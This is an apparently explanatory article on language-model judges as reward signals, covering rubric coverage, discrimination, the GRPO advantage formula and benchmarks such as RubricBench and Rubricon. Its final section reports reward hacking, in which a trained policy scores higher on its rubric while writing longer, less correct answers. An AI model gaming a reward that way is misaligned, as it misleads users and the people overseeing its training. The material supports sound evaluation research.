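# Language-model judges as reward signals: missing quality criteria and failure to tell responses apart

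## How a language model's judgement becomes a training reward

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. Researchers first used these judges as a cheaper alternative to human raters in evaluations. Developers now also train models with them. The model in training (the policy) writes several responses to a prompt. The judge assesses each response, and a fixed rule turns the assessment into a number (the reward). A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

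The judge affects training only through that one number. If the judge never checks some quality, the reward does nothing to improve it. If good and bad responses get the same number, the reward doesn't move the policy toward either.

### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often supply the reward by comparing the final number with a known answer or running the code against tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. It only works where a program can check the outcome. A parent who asks what to do about a child's fever could get a dozen different good replies, and no short program can tell them from the bad ones.

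Rewarding a response for its similarity to a single reference answer doesn't solve the problem. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure similarity by counting the word sequences that a response shares with the reference. According to Wolfe, these metrics tend to agree poorly with human preferences, since a response can differ from the reference without being worse.

The usual approach has been reinforcement learning from human feedback. People repeatedly pick the better of two responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a single score. This takes a lot of human labour, and the score doesn't show why one response beat another. Reward models also tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

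### From one overall score to a rubric

The simplest way to use a judge is to show it a prompt and a response and ask for a mark out of ten. Researchers moved away from this gradually. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the shift back to 2023 evaluation methods that split quality into separate dimensions. Constitutional AI, a 2022 training method, had already used written principles to guide a model's feedback, but it applied the same principles to every prompt, as Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

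The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using the model's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. A few months later, DeepSeek published *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which used a prompt telling the judge to write its own criteria and weights for each query and then give one overall score from 1 to 10.

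A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted and written for one prompt, that is set before the judge sees any response. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion for each response. The best-known collection of rubrics is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to evaluate models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a point value, which can be negative (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), so a response can lose points for doing something harmful as well as miss points for leaving something out.

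Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind for training instead of testing. They had OpenAI models write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from a reference answer. One medical prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis over the first four hours. Its rubric gives weight 5 to applying the right formula, 5 to recommending about 150 mEq, and 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, with smaller weights for other points. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

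The best rubric-trained policy achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a policy trained on a 1–10 score alone. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic lists missing what each prompt requires.

How much of the gain comes from the rubrics themselves? A smaller experiment helps here. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

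| What the judge had to work with | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt and response only, one overall mark | 23.9% |
| The same, plus a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer adds nearly eight points. A rubric built from a reference answer adds about four more, while a rubric built without one scores barely higher than the reference answer alone. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge behind it, and the rest comes from the checklist format. The main HealthBench result may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4o-mini judged the policies in both training and evaluation, so the policies may partly have learned what that judge tends to score highly. This is less likely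 to explain the GPQA gain, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

By 2026, developers of large production models were using judge-based rewards. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports replacing conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with "rubric-guided RL data" and a judge that reasons in text. The policy itself is the judge, and DeepSeek trains its responding and judging abilities together. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust, but Wolfe lists a preference for one's own output among the known biases of language-model judges, which could affect a policy that scores its own responses. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another large open model, describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference response. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics, to train a research agent that searches for sources and writes long cited answers.

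### Judging one response or two

The two laboratories' methods reflect a choice between pointwise and pairwise judging. A pointwise judge scores a single response on its own, while a pairwise judge sees two and decides which is better. A rubric reward is normally pointwise. In the set-up that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the common one, the judge gets the prompt, one response and one criterion, writes a short critique, and answers true or false.

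*DR Tulu* favours concrete criteria because they leave less room for a judge's biases and keep scores comparable from one run of the judge to the next. *Open Rubric System* (2026), however, argues that scoring responses one at a time limits how finely a judge can tell them apart. Both claims can be true. For example, two replies may each deserve a pass for "states when to seek emergency care" even though one lists the warning signs clearly and the other buries them in the last paragraph. A judge comparing the two could prefer the clearer one, but separate true-or-false verdicts would give both the same pass.

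Pairwise judging takes more computation, however. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons when the judge gives one overall preference per pair. Comparing each response with a fixed reference response takes only 16, but the judge doesn't compare the policy's responses directly with one another.

### The reward formula and the update

Once the judge has given its verdicts, an aggregation rule combines them. Zhang and colleagues give the usual weighted sum:

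r = (sum of the weights of the criteria that the response passes) / (sum of the positive weights)

The denominator includes only positive weights because negative weights belong to criteria that describe bad behaviour. A response meets such a criterion by doing the bad thing, which lowers its total. A response scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and can score below 0 if it does little right and something harmful. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights in their sums by wording pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10 instead of summing, and this gave their best results overall.

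The reward then goes to a training algorithm. Gunjal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and DeepSeek (for the specialist models that it later merges into V4) all use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its origin is DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a response group, and GRPO computes an advantage for each response in it:

advantage = (the response's reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

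Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far a single update can move the policy. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

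Two consequences of the formula are important for judges. First, the absolute level of the rewards does not affect the advantages: a group with rewards of 0.2 and 0.3 produces the same advantages as a group with 0.8 and 0.9 in the same places. For the same reason, a criterion that every response passes, or every response fails, has no effect either. Second, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, so GRPO cannot reward a good paragraph and penalize a bad one within the same response.

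### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a feverish child, and the rubric has four criteria:

- A: states when to seek emergency care (weight 5)
- B: takes the child's age into account (weight 3)
- C: advises giving fluids (weight 1)
- D: uses plain language (weight 1)

The policy writes four responses. The positive weights add up to 10, so Response 1, which passes A, B and D, gets (5 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.9.

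| Response | Criteria passed | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, D | 0.9 | 1.37 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 3 | B, D | 0.4 | −0.34 |
| 4 | D | 0.1 | −1.37 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantage of Response 1 is 0.4 / 0.29, or 1.37. This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer, would give an advantage of 1.19. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

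A developer could also use these four rewards without training anything. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes several responses, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score, which here is Response 1. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-N selection improved responses in their medical and science tests.

When a judge is used for selection, it only has to rank the best response first, so it would make no difference if it swapped Responses 3 and 4. In training the swap would matter, because every advantage feeds into the update. Mistakes also last longer in training, because a bad reward changes the policy that will write all the later answers, while a bad selection spoils only one.

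### Coverage and discrimination

Suppose Response 1 also tells the parent a maximum dose of a fever medicine, and the policy made this number up. None of the four criteria covers doses, so the reward stays at 0.9 and the advantage at 1.37. Every token shares that advantage, so the update makes the invented dose more likely along with the sound advice about emergency care. This is a failure of coverage, which is the share of a task's important qualities that the judge's criteria check. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a rubric used as a reward as a "proxy objective". The policy gets better at what the rubric lists, which may not be what the parent needs.

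Adding the missing criterion helps, but the penalty may still be too small. With a weight of −5 for "invents a medical fact", Response 1 drops to 0.4 and Response 2 leads with an advantage of 1.26. But the group's mean also falls, to 0.375, so Response 1 still has a small positive advantage of 0.14, and training still makes the policy slightly more likely to produce it. With these numbers, Response 1 falls below the mean only if the penalty for its invented dose is larger than 5⅓.

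If the original four criteria stay the same but a lenient judge passes all four responses on every criterion, every reward is 1. Every response then sits at the mean, and all the advantages are zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The responses differ as much as before, but this prompt no longer provides a signal for training the policy to prefer some of them over others. *RePO* (2025) describes the same loss of signal on tasks that are too easy or too hard, where all the samples earn the same reward. Here the cause is the judge's loss of discrimination, which is the ability to give different scores, in the right order, to responses of different quality to the same prompt.

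Near-ties can do more damage than exact ties. Suppose the lenient judge wrongly fails Response 2 on plain language, the criterion with the lowest weight. The rewards are now 1, 0.9, 1 and 1. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives Response 2 an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58. One wrong verdict on a minor criterion thus pushes harder against a decent response than the original, correct verdicts pushed against the worst one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses a 2025 proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation. Response 2's advantage would then be only −0.075, compared with −0.4 for the worst response in the original group. But the change would also weaken the signal from prompts where nearly every response fails and a few succeed, and those may be the prompts most worth learning from.

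Either failure can occur without the other because coverage depends on the list of criteria, while discrimination depends on the judge and the particular responses it grades. Someone who knows the task could therefore assess coverage before the policy writes any responses. In the invented-dose case, every verdict may be correct, with rewards spread widely from 0.1 to 0.9. In the lenient-judge case, the rubric may contain everything a paediatrician would ask for, including correct doses, but the judge will credit all four responses with those too.

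The two failures overlap when two responses differ only in a quality that no criterion checks, because the missing criterion makes the responses tie. Otherwise, a developer watching a training run can count ties in the rewards but can't detect a missing criterion there, since the group with the invented dose has the same four rewards as the group without it.

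## What rubrics leave out, and how coverage is measured

A developer can't detect a missing criterion from the rewards, so they have to compare the rubric with another description of what a good response needs, usually a rubric that experts wrote for the same prompt.

Criteria get lost in three main ways. The rubric's author, now often a language model, may never propose a criterion, may propose it but then drop it when cutting the list to a usable length, or may include it only as part of a broader one, as when "gives the right dose for the child's weight" becomes "gives accurate advice". *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two of these with faulty rubrics. One omits an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked. The other has a criterion so loosely specified that an incorrect response passes.

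### Recall, precision and hallucination rate

The usual measure of coverage is recall, the share of the expert's criteria that also appear in the generated rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, define it together with a measure of the opposite error:

recall = (expert criteria that at least one generated criterion matches) / (all expert criteria)

hallucination rate = (generated criteria that match no expert criterion) / (all generated criteria)

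Precision is 1 minus the hallucination rate.

In the example of the feverish child, a paediatrician's rubric might have the four earlier criteria (emergency care, the child's age, fluids, plain language) and a fifth, "gives no incorrect doses". A model might write four criteria: "says which symptoms need emergency care", "recommends fluids", "gives accurate medical information" and "has a reassuring tone". The first two match criteria in the paediatrician's rubric, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. The other two don't, so the hallucination rate is 2/4, or 50%. "Gives accurate medical information" overlaps with the criterion on doses but is much broader, so it counts as a miss under RubricBench's rules.

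Recall weights all criteria equally, so omitting the emergency-care criterion (weight 5) lowers it as much as omitting the one on plain language (weight 1). "Hallucination" is also a harsh word for what the second formula counts, since a reassuring tone may be a good criterion that the paediatrician didn't write down.

A language model usually decides which criteria match. RubricBench uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, which accepts a match only if the two criteria would pass and fail essentially the same responses. Human annotators checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with 79%. An error rate near one in five is large when two methods differ by only a few points.

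The strictness of the matching rule can matter even more. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) scores the similarity of two criteria from 0 to 1 and counts an expert criterion as missed if no generated criterion reaches a threshold. For one set of generated rubrics, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the share of missed criteria from 2.4% to 41.2%. Recall figures from papers with different matching rules therefore can't be compared directly.

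The expert rubric itself may be incomplete or ask for too much. RubricBench's annotators kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed subjective ones, so a real but debatable quality would not appear. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the physicians' own example responses on HealthBench don't score highly under the physicians' rubrics. Dhole's judge gave such responses an average of only 37%. Some of that may be error by the judge, a small 4-billion-parameter model. But the low scores also suggest that physicians have different things in mind when writing a reply than when writing a rubric, and perfect recall of the rubric's criteria would reproduce only what they had in mind for the rubric.

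Agreement among a model's own draft rubrics can't replace an expert rubric, because the model may leave out the same criteria every time. Chen and colleagues describe a study, GER-Eval, in which rubrics generated by the same model were consistent with each other but differed considerably from those generated by other models.

### How much better judges do with human criteria

To test whether the missing criteria matter, which recall doesn't show, RubricBench gives the same judge different rubrics and checks how often the judge picks the better of two responses.

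The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, covering chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose hard pairs. In many of them, the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, is better formatted or sounds more confident. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. These criteria include requirements the user never stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

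Each judge worked under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human preference, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
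| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Most judges are about 27 points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own. Without a rubric, two judges do worse than guessing, which is plausible because the benchmark favours pairs where the worse response looks better. These accuracies would therefore understate how well the judges do on ordinary pairs. The gap between the human rubric and the judge's own is smallest for Gemini-3-Pro, at 22 points, but about half of the difference between its gap and Gemini-3-Flash's comes from Gemini-3-Pro doing worse with the human rubric.

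A small control experiment suggests that the judges' rubrics are themselves a problem, not just how the judges apply them. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 54% with the same switch.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then measured the recall of five methods for generating rubrics:

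| Method | Average criteria | Recall | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The best method misses nearly half of the human criteria, even though it starts from high-level criteria people chose. Longer lists mostly have higher recall, but the human rubrics usually have only four to six criteria, so most of the extra criteria are ones the annotators didn't ask for.

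Another result in the paper suggests that omissions are not the only cause of the 27-point gap. With two human criteria picked at random, Gemini-3-Flash reaches 75.4%, but with OpenRubric's generated criteria it gets only 58%. The two rubrics have about the same recall, since two criteria are typically half of a human rubric or less. Either the unmatched criteria themselves lower the judge's score considerably, or the generated rubrics tend to miss exactly the criteria that decide between the responses.

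The case studies contain both problems. One user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the response to say so and define a supported subset. The model's rubric treats the request as feasible and adds demands the user never made, such as a particular software library. The judge then prefers a partial converter presented as complete over a response that states its limits.

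Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the winning response under the model's rubric is one that assumes a rate of 3%.

Generated rubrics do worst on safety. Gemini-3-Flash picks the right response in 25% of the safety pairs with OpenRubric's criteria and 91% with the human criteria. In many of these pairs, the right response is a refusal. A generated rubric often turns the details of the harmful request into a checklist, so the refusal fails every item.

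In all of these cases, the rubric lacks a criterion for questioning the request itself. When a model builds a rubric by breaking the prompt into parts, there is no obvious reason for the result to include a criterion such as "says that this can't be done".

Generating more criteria doesn't fix this. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of sampled criteria from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Repeated self-revision made little difference to either of the two judges they tried.

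### Losing good criteria in selection

Sometimes the model writes the right criterion, but that criterion doesn't make the final list. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured this loss in legal due diligence, where documents are checked before a company buys another or signs a major contract. One task is to review eight documents about a vendor and write a memo for a procurement committee. The expert rubric for that memo has 73 criteria, including one that requires the summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

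Their system uses five search processes, all running on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- A free-form search proposes criteria from the task and documents. The system pools four runs of it.
- An obligation search goes through the contracts one provision at a time.
- A cross-reference search follows each entity, such as a company, through all the documents and looks for inconsistencies.
- A fact search starts from facts stated in the documents and asks whether the finished analysis reflects them.
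- A refinement step returns to criteria already in the pool and restores details such as amounts and dates.

After removing duplicates, the system had between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task. On four held-out tasks, these pools had an average recall of 0.876. Rubrics from a single request to the same model had an average recall of 0.78 across the three task types.

A pool that size is too large to use directly as a reward. With about 390 criteria, 16 responses per prompt and one judge call per verdict, each prompt would take more than 6,000 calls. So the system ranks the criteria and keeps the highest-ranked ones. It has no access to the expert rubric at this point, so it favours criteria that are repeated in the pool, scoring each by its average similarity in meaning to its five nearest neighbours.

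To see how much the ranking loses, Karkehabadi and colleagues compared it with a selection that uses the expert rubric. At each step, this selection takes the candidate that covers the most expert criteria still uncovered. It can't be used in practice, but it shows what the pool contains. The coverage-selection gap is the difference in recall between the two.

| Criteria kept | Recall, ranked by repetition | Recall, informed selection | Gap (points) |
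| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 57.3 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 | 34.5 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 15.4 |

Sixty well-chosen criteria would cover everything the pool covers, but the 60 the system picks cover about a third of the expert rubric, far less than the full list from a single request.

Ranking by repetition fails because it scores a criterion highly when the pool contains many others like it. If the searches produce six versions of "states the total contract value", they raise one another's scores and all rank near the top, although five of them add nothing. A discrepancy that only one search found, such as one between a payment schedule and the text describing it, ranks low because few other candidates resemble it. The method scores each candidate separately, without checking what the list still lacks. Two alternatives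 that used a language model to prune the pool had even lower scores on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, because they removed useful rare criteria.

As in RubricBench, generating more output of the same kind added little. Each new type of search raised recall by 6 to 10 points, while extra output from the existing searches added at most 1.5. Different methods also miss different criteria. On two tasks, the pool and the single-request rubric together reached 0.934, compared with 0.895 for the pool alone and 0.829 for the single-request rubric alone.

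These results all come from four held-out tasks in one field. The model that decided whether two criteria match also wrote the candidates, and no person checked its decisions, so 0.876 may be too high. The gap between the two selections is less sensitive to this because both draw on the same pool and the same matching decisions. The gap was large on all four tasks.

### Merged criteria and other defects

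Merging criteria can destroy part of the signal even when the rubric still contains every requirement. In the earlier worked example, the four responses to the parent earned 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose the rubric's author had combined "states when to seek emergency care" (weight 5) and "takes the child's age into account" (weight 3) into a single criterion with weight 8. Only Response 1 does both, so it keeps its 0.9, but the other three all get 0.1. Training would then treat the response that describes the emergency signs the same as the one that mentions neither the signs nor the child's age.

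Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *THE HITCHHIKERS GUIDE TO RUBRIC QUALITY UNDERSTANDING AND ENRICHMENT*, include merging in RIFT, their taxonomy of nine rubric defects. They developed it from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The table illustrates each defect with the fever question.

| Defect | What it could look like in the fever rubric |
| --- | --- |
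| Subjective language | "The advice is appropriate", with no indication of what counts |
| Ungrounded verification | "The dose is correct", without the correct dose |
| Non-atomic (merged) | "Covers emergency signs, age and fluids" as one pass or fail |
| Missing criteria | Nothing on emergency care, though the parent asked when to go to hospital |
| Rigid | "Lists exactly five warning signs" |
| Redundant | "Uses plain language" and "is easy to understand" |
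| Hackable | "Mentions at least ten symptoms" |
| Misaligned | "Recommends a brand of thermometer" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Plain language gets weight 5, emergency care gets weight 1 |

The first three problems make verdicts vary between judges or runs. The other six are in the rubric's content, so a judge could apply the rubric perfectly and still reward the wrong things.

Aich and colleagues then deliberately added one defect at a time to 60 expert rubrics and tracked how 17 automatic quality measures changed. From those changes, a simple classifier identified the defect correctly 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight types. A language model that read the damaged rubrics was correct 57% of the time, but the comparison favours the classifier, which had the undamaged version as a baseline.

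Omissions were hard to detect any other way. When Aich and colleagues deleted criteria, the number of criteria fell, but those that remained were rated about as essential on average as before. A measure that rates criteria one by one can't detect a missing one. The count doesn't reveal omissions in a real rubric either, because there is no complete version to compare it with. Merging criteria even raised the score for their average relevance to the task's goals, because a combined criterion relates to more of those goals. Using that score to train a rubric generator would teach it to merge criteria.

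A rubric can also include a criterion but give it so little weight that it barely affects the score. In 10 of the 48 expert rubrics where weights could be compared with importance, less essential criteria tended to get more points. On average, a response could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and still keep 95% of the score. GPT-5.5, playing five expert personas, decided which criteria were essential, so these figures show disagreement between the rubric authors and a model, and the authors may sometimes have been right.

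### Judges with no written criteria

A judge that gives only an overall score or preference uses unwritten criteria, so there is no list to compare with an expert's and recall can't be calculated. RubricBench's no-rubric condition gives indirect evidence of these criteria. Judges that pick the worse response in more than half of its pairs presumably give a lot of weight to length, formatting or tone.

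A judge's explanation of its own scores is not a reliable guide to what it is measuring. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that judges' outputs often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. Agreement with human labels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge can match a fair number of labels for reasons unrelated to what the developer wants to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judging methods blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

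A more direct check is to ask the judge to score several stated criteria separately and also give an overall verdict. If the criterion scores explain little of the verdict, the verdict depends mostly on something unstated. If the criterion scores nearly always rise and fall together, they may all reflect one general impression. Feuer and colleagues discuss both problems in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), a paper on the design of benchmarks that use language-model judges.

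A judge can apply unstated criteria even when it has a good rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found this among the errors that remained with human rubrics. In one case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie by considering healthy hydration, which wasn't in the rubric. In another, the judge noted that a response failed a mandatory criterion but chose it anyway for its better explanation. These judges were choosing between two responses. If a judge only gives a separate verdict on each criterion and a fixed formula adds them up, it can't reweight the criteria this way, though it can still get a verdict wrong.

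### Searching for the missing criteria

The most direct remedy is to look for omissions on purpose. Rubricon, the system that Tkachenko and colleagues built, starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate the responses of a strong model from those of a weak one. It then adds criteria in four steps. It takes useful ones from the rejected drafts, checks the rubric against each explicit requirement in the prompt, and looks for flaws in deliberately bad responses that the rubric might overlook. The last step, completeness probing, works like this:

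1. A model writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A separate reviewer model sees the task and this response, but not the rubric, and lists anything important that is missing or incomplete.
3. Another model call discards points that are irrelevant or already covered and turns the rest into new criteria, each with a weight.

A rubric has left out something important if a response can satisfy every item and still lack it. Hiding the rubric prevents the reviewer from simply confirming that the response covers every item.

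Finally, the system removes any criterion that the weak model's responses pass clearly more often than the strong model's, or that an evasive response could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues didn't measure recall. They scored eight new responses per task with the generated rubric and with the expert rubric, and calculated how well the two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). These are the averages over four benchmarks:

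| Stage | Agreement with expert ranking | Average criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| + criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| + explicit prompt requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| + flaws in bad responses | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| + completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round of adding and pruning brought agreement to 0.428. The best competing method, which recursively splits broad criteria into narrower ones, reached 0.393. Completeness probing contributed only 0.007 in the first round and slightly lowered agreement on one of the four benchmarks. The search for flaws in bad responses and the final pruning both contributed more.

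Adding criteria can also make a rubric worse. For a question about a friend with a severe peanut allergy, agreement fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after the system added new criteria and before it pruned any. Combining all five drafts gave 0.402 with 103 criteria per task. Rubricon's final rubrics did better with less than a third as many criteria.

Rubricon's rubrics also worked better as rewards. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and used the physicians' rubrics to score it on held-out prompts. The policy trained with Rubricon scored 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the one trained with the recursive method.

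Rubricon's reviewer can only flag omissions that it recognizes. If neither the author nor the reviewer detects that a request is impossible, completeness probing won't produce a criterion about feasibility. The results on RubricBench's pairs are consistent with this limit. Rubricon was right in 59.8% of the comparisons where its scores clearly differed, barely ahead of the 59.3% for a general-purpose agent with no restrictions on how it built its rubrics.

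For each new health question, RubricRAG finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection with physician-written rubrics and puts those rubrics in the prompt as examples. With Qwen3-14B generating the rubrics, the share of missed criteria fell from 56.4% to 41.2% (at the 0.2 threshold), and the share of generated criteria with no match fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. The correlation between scores from the generated rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics was 0.43 with no examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with similar ones, so most of the gain came from choosing relevant examples.

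In one of Dhole's cases, a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model's rubric covers urgent transfer and general danger signs but omits how to work with the staff while waiting for transport. With retrieved examples, the rubric becomes more specific about preparing for the transfer, but it also becomes repetitive: one criterion rewards advising a transfer and another penalizes failing to stress it. Across the test set, the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. Duplicates don't reduce recall, but they give one quality extra weight in the reward.

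Tkachenko and colleagues tried a similar idea, giving the model expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset, and saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks were too different or that their detailed instructions were already sufficient. Their generator, GPT-5.1, is also much stronger than Qwen3-14B. Retrieval probably helps most when the model writing the rubrics is weak and the collection already contains expert rubrics for very similar questions.

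Where no such collection exists, a model can research the topic first. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent searches in several rounds for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes, and a model then turns this evidence into criteria. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on 1,000 prompts with such rubrics scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, a test of research answers, 3.8 points above the best competing system. The competing systems differed in training methods and data as well as rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the search.

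Experts apply some criteria without ever stating them, so no document contains them. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover these criteria from reviewers' margin comments on drafts. A model infers a rubric from past comments, uses it to predict what a reviewer would say about a marked passage, compares the prediction with the real comment, and revises the rubric where they differ. Over nine tasks, the average score for predicted comments rose from 2.9 out of 10 with no rubric to 4.7 with the first inferred rubric and 4.9 after revision. Only two of the tasks used comments that real reviewers had made in the course of their work. For the other seven, a language model created the drafts and the comments came from existing rubrics, so those tasks test whether the method can recover criteria that someone had already written down.

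## What happens when a model is trained on an incomplete rubric

An incomplete rubric does more damage in training than in evaluation because the policy changes in response to it. The policy learns to produce more of the content that earns points, and training doesn't penalize faults that no criterion mentions. A policy could therefore score higher on its rubric while writing worse responses, which is a form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice.

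### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's gaps

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics were written by language models and came from RubricHub, a public collection. Each domain had two training runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts in each domain.

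The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues had it grade the same responses as the training judge, with the same rubrics, to find that judge's errors, such as false credit. They also had it compare the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it, to find gaps in the rubrics. Since the same three models judged both times, a change in preference would suggest that the rubric was the cause.

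In the rubric-free comparison, each judge rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave each response an overall rating. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first.

### Higher rubric scores, worse responses

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel produced a majority winner both with and without the rubric on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, it favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The reverse happened on only 8.

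| Quality (rubric-free rating, 1–7) | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy did learn to cover more of what each question needed, but its average response also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

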